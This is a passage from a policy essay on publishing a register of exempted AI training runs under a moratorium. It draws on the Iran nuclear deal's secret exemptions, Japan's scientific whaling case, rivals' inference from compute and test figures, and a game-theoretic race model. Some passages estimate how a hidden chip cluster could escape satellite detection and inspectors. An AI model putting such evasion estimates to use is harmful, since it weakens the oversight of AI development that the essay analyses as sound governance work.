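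Plans change for good reasons in both training and medicine. Engineers restart runs after hardware failures and adjust technical settings, and making each adjustment public would burden them and reveal a lot to competitors. The European distinction between substantial and minor changes would help. A new purpose or a larger computation limit would need a fresh decision and a public amendment, while changes to the settings could stay in the confidential file.

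Outsiders could check some of this. A journalist or a rival government could use the public dates to work out that a run was late, or that a developer had never filed its final report. They usually could not tell whether the training had served its stated purpose, because the evidence would be in the code, the data and the finished model. The granting body's inspectors would have to check that, and the body could then publish a short finding on whether the run had matched its plan. The number of cases would be less of an obstacle than it is for FDA, which deals with thousands of trials. Few developers can afford the largest runs, so inspectors could probably examine every one.

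Fines on the American scale would do little to deter a company that can pay for such a run. A different European rule looks more promising. Under the 2014 regulation, a sponsor may use data from an earlier trial to support a new application only if it registered that trial publicly before it began (for trials that predate the regulation, publication in a peer-reviewed journal also counts). The sponsor has to comply to get something it wants, and no official has to decide whether to prosecute. A moratorium's administrators could likewise refuse a new exemption to any developer with an overdue report or an unexplained departure from its plan. This would not deter a developer that needed only one run, so the agreement would also need a way to stop that developer from using the model.

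The American rule on devices is a poor model for a register of AI training runs. If a developer could keep the details of an exempted run secret until it released a product, abandoned runs, failed runs and most safety research would stay hidden indefinitely. A fixed date for disclosure, even a distant one, would be safer.

Registration is also weaker against undeclared runs. A clinical trial needs hospitals, participants and usually an ethics committee, and any of them may notice that it is missing from the registry. A secret training run needs a data centre and staff who keep quiet, so a register can expose a departure from a declared plan much more easily than an undeclared run.

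## Secret and public exemptions compared: the Iran nuclear deal and scientific whaling

The chemicals register and the clinical-trial registries are public, so they cannot show what happens when a body grants exemptions in secret. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal can, because its supervising commission decided in confidence what Iran could keep. A research institute revealed the decisions more than seven months later. By contrast, Japan filed its scientific whaling plans and permits with the whaling treaty's commission, and its catches were on record. In 2014 the International Court of Justice used that record to rule that Japan's permits did not qualify for the treaty's research exemption.

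### What the Joint Commission allowed

The Iran nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), lifted sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. The other participants were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The main text was public. One of its annexes, *JCPOA Annex IV* (EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service), set up a Joint Commission of all the participants. The commission normally decides by consensus, and its work is confidential unless it decides otherwise.

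The deal took effect on 16 January 2016, known as Implementation Day. In the ten days before that, the commission made three decisions that later caused trouble.

The first concerned low-enriched uranium, which fuels power stations but can become bomb material if a state enriches it further. The deal capped Iran's stock at 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, or the equivalent in other chemical forms. On 6 January the commission decided that unrecoverable uranium in solid, liquid and sludge waste did not count towards the cap. It set two conditions, reproduced in *Communication datée du 21 décembre 2016 envoyée à l’Agence* (2017), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Iran had to store the waste under IAEA safeguards, and for 15 years it could not build or run a plant able to recover the uranium. The commission also excluded laboratory contamination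 enriched to nearly 20%, which is much closer to weapons grade.

The second decision concerned hot cells, which are shielded chambers for handling highly radioactive material. Producers of medical isotopes need them, but a state can also use large ones to separate plutonium for a bomb. The deal therefore barred cells larger than six cubic metres for 15 years unless the commission approved them. On 14 January the Joint Commission (2016) allowed Iran to keep operating 19 oversized cells in Tehran and Karaj, which ranged from about 9 to 47 cubic metres by the dimensions in the decision. Iran could use them only for industrial or medical isotopes and, in some cells, for non-destructive examination of irradiated material. The IAEA had to verify this.

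Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium, and such reactors can produce plutonium. Iran could keep 130 tonnes of heavy water. In a separate decision the same day, the Joint Commission (2016) accepted Iran's plan to send any excess abroad, where it would stay under IAEA verification until Iran sold it.

Only the hot-cell decision was a type of exemption that the deal expressly provided for. For the uranium and the heavy water, the commission relied on its general power to give guidance, and described each decision as a "common understanding" of what Iran's commitments covered. A body supervising a moratorium on AI training could similarly rule, for example, that computation used to generate training data does not count towards the FLOP limit. Such a ruling could allow as much computation as an exemption, but it would not appear in a register that listed only formal exemptions.

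### The disclosure and the dispute

Albright and Stricker (2016) disclosed the commission's decisions on 1 September in *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed*. Their employer, the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, had been neutral on whether the deal should go ahead. A senior official told them that without the decisions, some of Iran's facilities would not have complied by Implementation Day.

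Albright and Stricker objected to the secrecy, arguing that without outside scrutiny Iran could try to "systematically weaken" the deal. Iran appeared to be seeking more large hot cells, and a new working group was considering another 100 to 200 kg of low-enriched uranium left in a mothballed plant. Iran was also storing surplus heavy water in Oman, which it still controlled and had no buyer for. Albright and Stricker wanted the United States to accept an exemption only if the commission published it at the same time.

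In a briefing published by the US State Department (2016), its spokesman, John Kirby, denied that the commission had loosened any commitment or allowed anything that would help Iran in a "breakout", a rush to make material for a bomb. He would not say whether it had granted exemptions. He said that Iran had not held more than 300 kg of "usable" low-enriched uranium at any time since Implementation Day. A reporter then read him the clause, which does not contain the word "usable". In the White House's *Press Gaggle by Press Secretary Josh Earnest and Senior Advisor Brian Deese* (2016), held the same day, Earnest said that international inspectors had verified Iran's compliance, but acknowledged that he had not read the precise report.

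Kirby's technical point was reasonable, because Iran would have had to recover the uranium from the waste before feeding it into a centrifuge. But the facts that best supported him, the storage conditions and the 15-year ban on recovery plants, were in a decision he could not discuss. He seemed to reporters to be inventing a new limit on the spot.

The Wisconsin Project, a group that works against the spread of nuclear weapons, took a position between the two sides. It thought the exemptions looked minor, because Iran would have to report any recovery of the uranium to the IAEA and would break two agreements if it misused the hot cells. But it worried about the secrecy, because the commission could also approve research on uranium-metal fuel, tests of new centrifuges, exports of enrichment technology and certain explosive detonators for non-nuclear use, and the public might never find out.

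The two sides also disagreed about the amount of uranium, which some critics of the disclosure called too small to matter. Albright and Stricker's *In Response to Reactions over our JCPOA Exemptions Paper* cited a preliminary estimate by a former IAEA safeguards official that it could exceed 100 kg, a third of the cap. Global News' *Iran nuclear deal documents released by world powers* later reported that Iran had held more than 100 kg of waste containing such uranium when it agreed to the deal. That figure may be the weight of the waste rather than of the uranium in it. The decision gives no total, so its eventual publication did not settle the question.

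Confidential briefings did not reassure everyone either, and outsiders could not check the conflicting accounts of them. Kirby said that the administration had briefed Congress frequently and comprehensively on the commission's work. Senator Bob Menendez, a senior member of the Foreign Relations Committee, told Reuters that he had received no briefing on the exemptions, and congressional sources told the Wisconsin Project that members of the Intelligence Committee had not either.

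The evidence did not fully support the charge of systematic weakening. All three decisions helped Iran, but the commission took them within ten days to get the deal started, so they do not establish a trend. The denial was also weak, because a reader who compares the 19 cells with the six-cubic-metre limit would naturally call the decision an exemption, whatever its effect on Iran's ability to build a bomb.

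### What earlier publication would have cost and gained

The participants released the decisions through the IAEA on 23 December 2016, almost a year after adopting them. In its covering letter, quoted in VOA's *IAEA Publishes Restricted Documents on Iran Nuclear Activities* (2016), the EU described them as "merely providing clarifications" and did not explain the timing. Donald Trump, a strong critic of the deal, was about to become president. Two officials from one of the governments involved told Global News that the release was meant to show unity after critics in Congress had seized on the issue.

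Defenders of secrecy had offered two main reasons. Some experts told Albright and Stricker that Iran might walk away if the exemptions became public. Kirby said that diplomatic discussions are confidential unless all the parties agree otherwise. That is a good argument for protecting what each government says in those discussions, but a reporter had asked him about decisions, and a commission can publish a decision without revealing who argued for it.

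The fear that Iran would object proved exaggerated, at least by December. Publication required the commission's agreement, normally by consensus, and Iran's state news agency published extracts (IRNA, 2016). Publishing in January might have been harder because sanctions were still in place and opponents in Washington or Tehran could have used the decisions to delay the deal. By December much of the content had leaked, and Iran had an interest in showing that it was following the rules. The later release therefore doesn't show what problems publication would have caused at the start.

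Publication seems to have revealed little sensitive technical information. The commission published the dimensions of every hot cell to within a few centimetres, so its members evidently did not think them sensitive. It was more careful with centrifuges. It released the blank form on which Iran had to describe each type of machine, with rows for items such as rotor length and estimated output, but not the figures Iran would enter. Readers could therefore see what kinds of information the inspectors would have, but not the details that would help someone build a better centrifuge.

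Earlier publication would also have answered one of Albright and Stricker's main questions, whether the IAEA regularly checked all the exempted hot cells, because the decision required continuing verification of all 19. Publication would have let critics ask more precise questions too, since the text mentions earlier IAEA monitoring for only five of the cells. The Washington Institute, a think tank, complained that outside experts could not form an informed opinion of how the deal was working because information about what the commission allowed had come largely from news leaks.

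The next decision shows what such experts can do with a text. On 10 January 2017 the Joint Commission (2017) required Iran to remove the uranium left in the mothballed plant by flushing the equipment with depleted uranium until the output was no more enriched than natural uranium. The IAEA had to verify the result. According to the IAEA's *Communication Dated 21 December 2016 to the Agency* (2016), an additional decision from the commission went online two days later, on 12 January.

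Albright (2017), in *Comment on New Joint Commission Decision to Address Iran's Hold Up Material*, called the attempt at dilution an improvement on the treatment of the waste. He suggested that the mixing might be incomplete, because the commission had no obvious reason to ban a plant for recovering the uranium if flushing really diluted it. He also asked why the decision provided for future use of the plant. These questions were narrower and more useful than those of September, when the dispute was about whether any exemptions existed.

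Publicity probably doesn't explain the stricter terms, because the commission had already ordered a similar flushing of another production line in its secret decision of January 2016. Secrecy also explains little of the deal's later troubles. Trump had opposed the deal before the disclosure, and the United States withdrew in 2018. World Nuclear News' *Joint Commission discusses practical solutions to Iran deal* reported that Iran went over the 300 kg cap the following year, after the United States had reimposed sanctions. The secrecy did more limited damage by giving opponents a true story about hidden concessions and leaving officials unable to explain why the concessions might be harmless.

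### The whaling exemption

Article VIII of the 1946 whaling treaty lets any member government permit its nationals to kill whales for scientific research, in whatever numbers and on whatever conditions it thinks fit. Whaling under a valid permit is exempt from the treaty's other rules. Japan gave its permits to the Institute of Cetacean Research, a foundation that the government subsidised and supervised, so the government was close to exempting itself.

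In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which runs the treaty, adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. It took effect for Japan after the 1986–87 season. The next season Japan started an Antarctic research programme, JARPA, which killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years.

The treaty balances this freedom by requiring governments to report every permit to the whaling commission at once. Since 1979, governments have also had to submit proposed permits in advance to the commission's Scientific Committee, made up mainly of scientists nominated by member states. Each proposal must state the research aims, the number, sex, size and stock of the animals, the likely effect on that stock, and how foreign scientists can take part. The committee can criticise a permit but cannot block it.

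Japan submitted the plan for a larger programme, JARPA II, in March 2005. Sixty-three members of the committee refused to join the review because they had not finished assessing the first programme, and sent separate comments criticising the new plan's aims and methods. Japan issued the first permits that November anyway. Critics had the plan before Japan killed any whales under it, but they had no power to stop it. Australia took Japan to court in 2010, and the judgment came almost four years later.

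### How the Court tested the permits

In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice asked whether the design and execution of Japan's whaling programme were reasonable in relation to the programme's stated aims. The Court therefore judged Japan's conduct against Japan's own research plan, without trying to define scientific research or determine what Japanese officials intended. It expected Japan to explain why the programme was reasonable, because Japan had issued the permits.

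The plan set a target for each species, and the catches were on record:

| Species | Target per season | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke whale | 850, plus or minus 10% | 853 in the first season, about 450 a year on average, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin whale | 10 in each of the first two seasons, then 50 | 18 in the first seven seasons together |
| Humpback whale | None in the first two seasons, then 50 | None |

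Japan blamed the low minke catches on a fire aboard its main ship and on sabotage by anti-whaling activists. The Court accepted that sabotage might have reduced some catches, but they had already fallen, to 505 and 551, in the two seasons before the incidents Japan described. Japan also argued that a smaller catch could still produce useful results if the research ran longer or accepted less accuracy. This argument damaged its case because it had never properly explained why it needed 850 whales.

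Japan had justified the larger minke target partly by its aim of modelling how minke, fin and humpback whales compete for food, and its plan called for killing whales of all three species. It killed few fin whales and no humpbacks but never revised its aims or targets. Even the planned fin and humpback catches were too small by Japan's own calculations.

The Court then compared the research output with the stated purpose. Japan cited only two peer-reviewed papers from a programme that had killed about 3,600 minke whales. One used data from seven whales and the other from two, and neither addressed the programme's aims. The judges recognised that the main results would come only after a full research period, but the first six-year phase had already ended.

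The Court relied on more than the filed record. During the hearings, a judge asked what analysis Japan had done of non-lethal methods. Japan named two documents, but neither contained such an analysis for JARPA II. Australia's experts questioned the sample sizes, and Japan's own expert conceded that Japan's scientists had not always explained them clearly. The Court also noted that in 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency had told a parliamentary committee that the programme was needed for a stable supply of minke meat.

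The Court found, by twelve votes to four, that the permits fell outside the research exemption and that Japan had broken the moratorium. It accepted that the programme involved broadly scientific activities, and saw no need to decide whether it was commercial whaling in disguise, as Australia alleged. It ruled against Japan because the evidence did not show that the programme's design and execution were reasonable in relation to its stated aims.

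The International Court of Justice also found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had met its duty to submit its plans for review. A state can therefore file all the required information on time and still misuse an exemption. A moratorium on AI training would need someone with the power to act on what developers file.

### What Japan did next

The Court ordered Japan to revoke the JARPA II permits and to issue no more for that programme. Japan complied and killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season. But in late 2015 it began a new research programme there, with a target of 333 minke whales a year. This was far below the old target of 850, though more than three times the number it had killed in 2012–13.

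The judgment did not cover the new programme, so Australia would have needed to bring a new case. Australia had asked for a general order against permits that were not for scientific research, but the Court declined because the treaty already barred every member from issuing them. In October 2015 Japan made a new case much harder to bring by excluding disputes over living marine resources from the cases it would automatically let the Court hear.

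In December 2018 Japan announced that it would leave the whaling commission, and it left on 30 June 2019. Its main complaint was that the commission would not allow commercial whaling again, so the departure was not simply a response to the judgment. Five years after the judgment, Japan had ended the Antarctic hunt that Australia had challenged in court, but it had also left the treaty whose rules the Court had enforced and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

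### Using the two cases for training runs

Two cases cannot establish a general rule about secrecy, and both are well known because something went wrong. Any harmless exemptions that other bodies granted in secret and nobody discovered would be missing from the comparison. Whaling is also easier for outsiders to check than AI training, because whales are easy to count and Australia was willing to spend years on a lawsuit.

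Even so, the Court's method would work well for exempted training runs. Suppose a developer obtains an exemption for a safety experiment that it says needs 10^25 FLOP. It stops at 3×10^24, reports that the experiment succeeded, and then asks for another 10^25 for similar work. The granting body should ask why the first estimate was so high, as the judges did with the 850 whales. An unused allowance is itself a risk, because the developer could spend it on something else.

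Research output would be harder to use as evidence for AI training runs than for whaling. A whaling programme that publishes few papers has probably done little research, but an AI developer may have good reasons not to publish what a dangerous model can do. The inspectors who check a run against its plan would therefore need to read the unpublished results too. If only published papers counted, honest safety researchers could appear to be cheating, and a developer could hide a misused run behind a few easy publications.

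The Iran case suggests that the granting body should keep its discussions private but publish its decisions when it makes them, including rulings on what counts towards the limit. Each decision should include an amount, because without one, outsiders could not settle how much the uranium exemption mattered.

The main weakness of the whaling model is its slowness. Japan issued the first JARPA II permit more than eight years before the judgment, while an exempted training run might last only months. The granting body would have to check the work against the plan during the run and have the power to stop the run, because a court that ruled years later could not undo the training.

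## What a published entry would tell a rival

The judges in the whaling case could compare Japan's catches with its targets because the number of whales killed was public. Checking an exempted training run in the same way requires knowing how much computation it used, when and where it took place, which chips it ran on, what it was for, how it worked and how well the model performed. Inspectors can read all of this in the confidential file, but if the granting body published it, competitors and hostile governments could read it too.

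Who is harmed depends on what the entry reveals. Publishing a trade secret harms the company that owned it, which could agree to publication or ask for compensation. Exposing a site or military aim harms the state that hosts the run. Spreading capability can endanger everyone, because a method that makes training cheaper also makes it easier to train a dangerous model in secret.

A company's consent removes only the commercial objection to publishing details of its training run. A developer might gladly publish a new method to attract customers or staff, but under a moratorium the body that grants exemptions could still have good reason to forbid it, because the method could help others train AI systems. The name of a partner hospital could be a valuable commercial secret even though it wouldn't help anyone train one.

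### Each fact by itself

The total FLOP of a run gives a rival a rough idea of its cost and ambition, but does not show whether the run worked. The total also needs a definition, because developers train a model in stages. The model first learns to predict text in pretraining, then practises tasks in reinforcement learning, where the training program rewards success. A figure that left out reinforcement learning could make a run look much smaller than it was.

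The start date shows when a developer had its chips and plan ready, and the end date shows roughly when a new model will exist. If a run ends early, a rival can't tell from the date alone whether it failed or reached its goal sooner than expected.

An address is more useful to a spy or a saboteur than to a competitor. After the run ends, the site may hold the finished weights. Anyone who copied them would have the model without needing a large training run.

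The type of chip shows which suppliers a developer depends on. In a country under export controls, it could also reveal that a company had obtained banned chips, or that domestic chips had become good enough for a large run. A hacker would learn which hardware and control software to study.

The more precisely an entry states a training run's purpose, the more it reveals to a rival. "Medical technology" would reveal almost nothing. A purpose precise enough to compare with the outcome, such as "measuring how well a model can attack the software of power grids", would reveal that a government considers such attacks plausible and perhaps that it fears for its own grid. An equally precise commercial purpose would reveal what product a company is planning.

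The training method is the most valuable part of an entry to rivals. A label such as "reinforcement learning" reveals little because every large developer already uses the technique. But a rival that knew the mixture of training data, the order of the stages and the technical settings could skip months of failed experiments. These details are also the least useful to the public, because outsiders could not check them without access to the code.

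Test results show what the model can do but not how the developer achieved it. Bad results are informative too, as they are in drug development.

### Facts in combination

Some facts that look harmless separately reveal a secret when a rival puts them together:

| Facts published together | What a rival could work out | Main harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type, number of chips and dates | The total FLOP, to within about 25% | Trade secrets |
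| The same facts and the total FLOP | How efficiently the developer runs its chips | Trade secrets |
| Total FLOP and a general test score | Algorithmic efficiency | Trade secrets, and some spread of capability |
| Dates and test scores | The pace of progress, and sometimes the identity of an unnamed model | Trade secrets |
| Site and end date | Where and when to look for a finished model to steal | National security and spread of capability |
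| Purpose and the ministry that pays | A military aim | National security |

The first two rows follow from simple arithmetic. The size of a run is the number of chips, multiplied by the peak speed of each chip, the utilisation and the time. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into useful work. Take a run on 5,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation for 60 days of 86,400 seconds:

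5,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (60 × 86,400) ≈ 10^25 FLOP

If the granting body agreed to publish the chips and the dates but not the total compute, withholding the total would protect very little. Manufacturers advertise the peak speed of their chips, and large runs commonly achieve 30% to 50% of it. From these figures, a rival would put this run between 0.8 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Publishing the total as well would reveal the utilisation, the only number still missing from the equation. Utilisation depends on engineering skill, since thousands of chips have to exchange data without waiting for one another. A competitor stuck at 30% would learn that it was possible to get a third more training from the same chips.

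### From computation to a lead

Total FLOP and a test score together reveal more than anything in that equation. Suppose the 10^25 FLOP run produces a general-purpose model, and other models of the same measured ability usually need 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer has then used a sixth of the usual computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so the developer would be roughly a year ahead.

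A rival would learn much less from either number alone. It could not tell from the FLOP figure whether the run was a breakthrough or a failure, or from the score whether the developer had found a better method or simply paid for more computation.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses the same logic for the whole industry. It combines capability scores with data on training computation to estimate how much progress came from larger runs and how much from better software. A rival could apply this method to a register, and each entry that listed both a capability score and the computation used would make the estimate more precise.

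The result for a single run would still be rough. At the slower rate that Scher and colleagues cite, about threefold a year, a sixfold advantage amounts to about 20 months. The result depends as much on the comparison figure. If similar models needed only 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the advantage would shrink to threefold, or about seven months at the faster rate. Test scores also vary with how the tester sets up the model.

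Rounding the compute figure would make a rival's inference much less precise. If the entry gave only a range of 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the same score would be consistent with anything from a lead of about a year to a lag of about three months. The granting body could still confirm the exact figure from the confidential file.

The calculation would not work for many exempted runs. A model that reads medical scans has no score on a general test, and a rival could not easily compare it with a chatbot. The risk is greatest for safety experiments on general-purpose models, where developers all use similar tests and the results apply to their main products.

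A competitor that learned it was a year behind would know that a large saving exists, but not which of many changes produced it. Knowing that the saving exists could justify searching for it, trying to hire the people responsible or trying to steal the method. Leaving the method out of the entry gives some protection, though less than it may seem, because staff often move between companies in this field.

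### What developers now reveal and withhold

AI companies' voluntary disclosures give some idea of which facts they consider dangerous to share. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, released internal data on the training of the company's Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The main figure, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, was that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new records. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people often overestimate the computation behind the company's models, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 机器之心.

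The 10^26 figure was only an upper limit for an unnamed majority of models, but readers could infer a lot from it. The models' test scores were already public, so if a rival had assumed that a model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and learned that the true figure was below 10^26, it would conclude that Anthropic's methods were at least three times as efficient as it had thought.

Outsiders began inferring the rest almost immediately. On 5 December, backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that many of the models had used "considerably less" than the limit and that the figure included reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, a regular on the forum, replied that "most" left room for exceptions, and guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10^26 while several of the smaller Opus models had used less.

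An upper limit can also be true and still mislead. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, later read the private version. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated from it that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. "Under 10^26" has the same weakness, since it covers both a run of 9 × 10^25 and one a tenth of that size.

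Kaplan's article also included Anthropic's pretraining loss, published in response to a similar disclosure by OpenAI. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan notes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and that laboratories rarely share it.

Loss, combined with test scores, helps show where an improvement came from. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, according to Radar Digital, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A competitor could reasonably conclude that most of the gain came from reinforcement learning, and move researchers and chips to it.

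METR's investigation of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research provides the clearest evidence of what a developer wants to hide. METR staff worked with the company's internal data from August to October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what they saw, which includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computation used for each, the scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. This information would give a rival a nearly complete capability roadmap.

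METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

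METR listed in a table what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it could not discuss some of its evidence, namely key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It could still publish capability scores for unreleased models, its conclusion that progress had roughly doubled in speed, and its guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

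Anthropic thus allowed METR to publish how far its models had advanced while hiding much of the evidence about why. But METR also published its confident finding that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration in scores. A rival could infer from this that Anthropic was getting more from each FLOP or tuning its models more closely to the tests, but could not infer the size of any efficiency gain or the methods behind it.

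McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to a post reported by the Associated Press and quoted by Brinsa. McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That argument combines a harm to Anthropic with a harm to everyone else, and a granting body would need to separate them. Publishing estimates of algorithmic progress might cause both harms. A forecast of when Anthropic expected to finish its next model would mostly be a commercial secret.

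A company's redactions are imperfect evidence that information is dangerous to publish, since the company may also want to hide things that are merely embarrassing. Bot Mutiny reports that, partway through the investigation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation between capabilities and safety work. It is unclear whether the split was too sensitive to share or the company had another reason.

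Anthropic has nonetheless been willing to publish how it divides its computation. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes this division among three measures meant to inform the public. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that every AI company regularly publish this division as percentages and that an independent auditor check them. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computation for research to improve capabilities.

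Publishing an exempted project's share of its developer's chips as a percentage is attractive because it reveals priorities without revealing methods. But the percentage hides the absolute number only while the developer's total is secret. If a rival knows that the developer owns a million chips, and the register lists the project's share as 5%, the rival can calculate that the project has 50,000.

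Dates and scores can help identify a model even when its name is withheld. METR's graph gave unreleased models neutral labels such as "Model 4". In the LessWrong post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that two of the unnamed models had the same dates as public ones, and took them to be different versions of the same pretrained models. dprkay also guessed from the timing and the high score that Model 4 belonged to the Mythos family.

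Reporters read Kaplan's charts the same way a month later. 机器之心 picked out three points labelled only "internal models" and dated August, September and November. It reported that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, then Anthropic's strongest public model. A competitor could draw the same conclusion from a register that replaced a developer's name with a code but kept exact dates and scores.

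### What rivals can already see

Publishing a fact does no new harm if rivals already have it, and they can already see much of the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, but it traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them.

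Cooling equipment reveals large data centres. A site with 10,000 chips of the H100 class draws about 10 megawatts and needs large water-cooled plant, which looks out of proportion to the small building. The coolers for 1,000 chips resemble those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. In the one analysis behind these limits, a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all those below, though intelligence agencies can presumably do better.

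The address of a very large data centre is hard to keep secret. Satellite images show the building, its cooling and perhaps its power supply, but not which chips are training a model, for what purpose or when the model will be ready. For a well-known site, the sensitive part of a register entry would be the link between the site and a particular training run.

The run in the worked example used 5,000 chips, about half the number a site needs for satellites to detect it reliably. If the run had its own building, the register might be the first public source to reveal the location, but if it used one corner of a large site, the address would add little. A rule to publish every address, or to withhold every address, would therefore handle one of these cases badly. The name of the country might be enough for most readers.

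Training methods are much harder to observe from outside, and publishing them could do more damage under a moratorium. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a determined state might be able to hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-class chips. At 40% utilisation, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need about 174 days for a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the register revealed a method that cut the requirement to 10^25 FLOP, the same cluster could finish in 29 days, giving inspectors and spies about five months less to notice it.

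Some advocates of a slowdown have argued that publishing algorithms would be safe if inspectors monitored every cluster large enough to use them. backslashN attributes this argument to a proposal called Plan A and fears that Kaplan's figures undermine it, because useful models now seem to need less computation than Plan A's supporters assumed. This is plausible but depends on the exact numbers. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would still take more than nine months to reach 10^26 FLOP, but it could more easily train models that needed "considerably less".

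The hidden cluster's owner can learn from a FLOP figure that a method needing less computation exists, but still has to find that method to benefit from it. The granting body therefore has a much stronger reason to withhold methods from the public entry than to withhold the amount of computation, which readers need to compare the run with its permitted limit.

### Gaps as signals

Withholding a fact can also inform a rival. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without an outside trigger, and an American journal printed their report. Early in 1942 Flerov looked through foreign journals to see how other physicists had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading American researchers on nuclear fission had stopped publishing on the subject.

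American physicists had been holding back papers since 1940, mainly to keep them from Germany. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the papers were missing from the journals in a library, and correctly concluded that the United States was secretly working on a bomb. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project, and the Soviet government ordered uranium research to resume that autumn. His letter was probably not the main cause, since Soviet spies had already sent reports on British bomb research.

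The silence gave the project away because people who had published often all stopped publishing on one subject at once. Flerov could infer from this that a bomb project existed, but he learned nothing about how to build a bomb, which was the most important thing to protect.

A register would create the same kind of pattern. Suppose it lists 20 exempted runs, and 18 of the entries state a specific purpose. A foreign intelligence service would concentrate on the other two. If the rules allowed every entry to show only a broad category, omissions would no longer single out any run. But honest developers could not use the register to explain themselves, and critics would have less to check.

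If a field is optional, developers with good test results have a reason to fill it in, so readers will tend to assume that a blank means a bad result. Developers with mediocre results then have a reason to publish too, and the pressure can spread until only those with the worst results or the most secret projects leave the field blank. A fixed rule on which results to publish would remove that pressure.

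Explaining why information is missing from an entry can reveal as much as the omission itself. METR found that some of Anthropic's redactions were hard to describe clearly without exposing the information the company wanted removed. If a granting body wrote "withheld because the method would help others train more cheaply" beside a single entry, every rival would learn which developer had found such a method.

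## Whether publication calms rivals or speeds up a race

The harm a revealing entry does depends partly on how rival governments react. Supporters of openness expect publication to reassure them, because a government that can see the purpose and size of another state's exempted runs has less reason to assume the worst. Sceptics expect publication to provoke them, because a government that learns its rival is ahead, or only just behind, might speed up its own work or demand an exemption of the same size.

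The same register entry could calm rivals or speed up a race. Game theorists have studied the closely related question of whether competitors in a dangerous technology race take more risks when they know each other's strength.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. They made four main assumptions:

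- Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than taking risks.
- Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1 and subtracts it from its capability to get its score. The highest score wins.
- The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If it fails, the result is a disaster for everyone.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

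Suppose each of two teams knows only its own capability, x. In equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing its choice alone, each sets its safety at x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks because they are unlikely to win otherwise.

If both teams' capabilities are public, how safe the leader can be without losing its lead depends on the gap between them, Δ. The weaker team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to the weaker team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. These are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can choose that level and keep its lead, or choose full safety if Δ is larger than e.

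In an example race between two bitter rivals, with e = 1 and µ = 2, the leader has a capability of 1.5. If the leader does not know its rival's capability, it sets its safety at 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25%. If it learns that its rival is at 1.2, a gap of only 0.3, it cuts its safety to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%. If it learns instead that its rival is at 0.3, it can choose full safety, and the risk falls to zero.

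The formulas also give the average risk over all the capabilities that two teams might have:

| What each team knows | Bitter rivals, skill matters more (e = 1, µ = 2) | Milder rivals, skill matters less (e = 0.5, µ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

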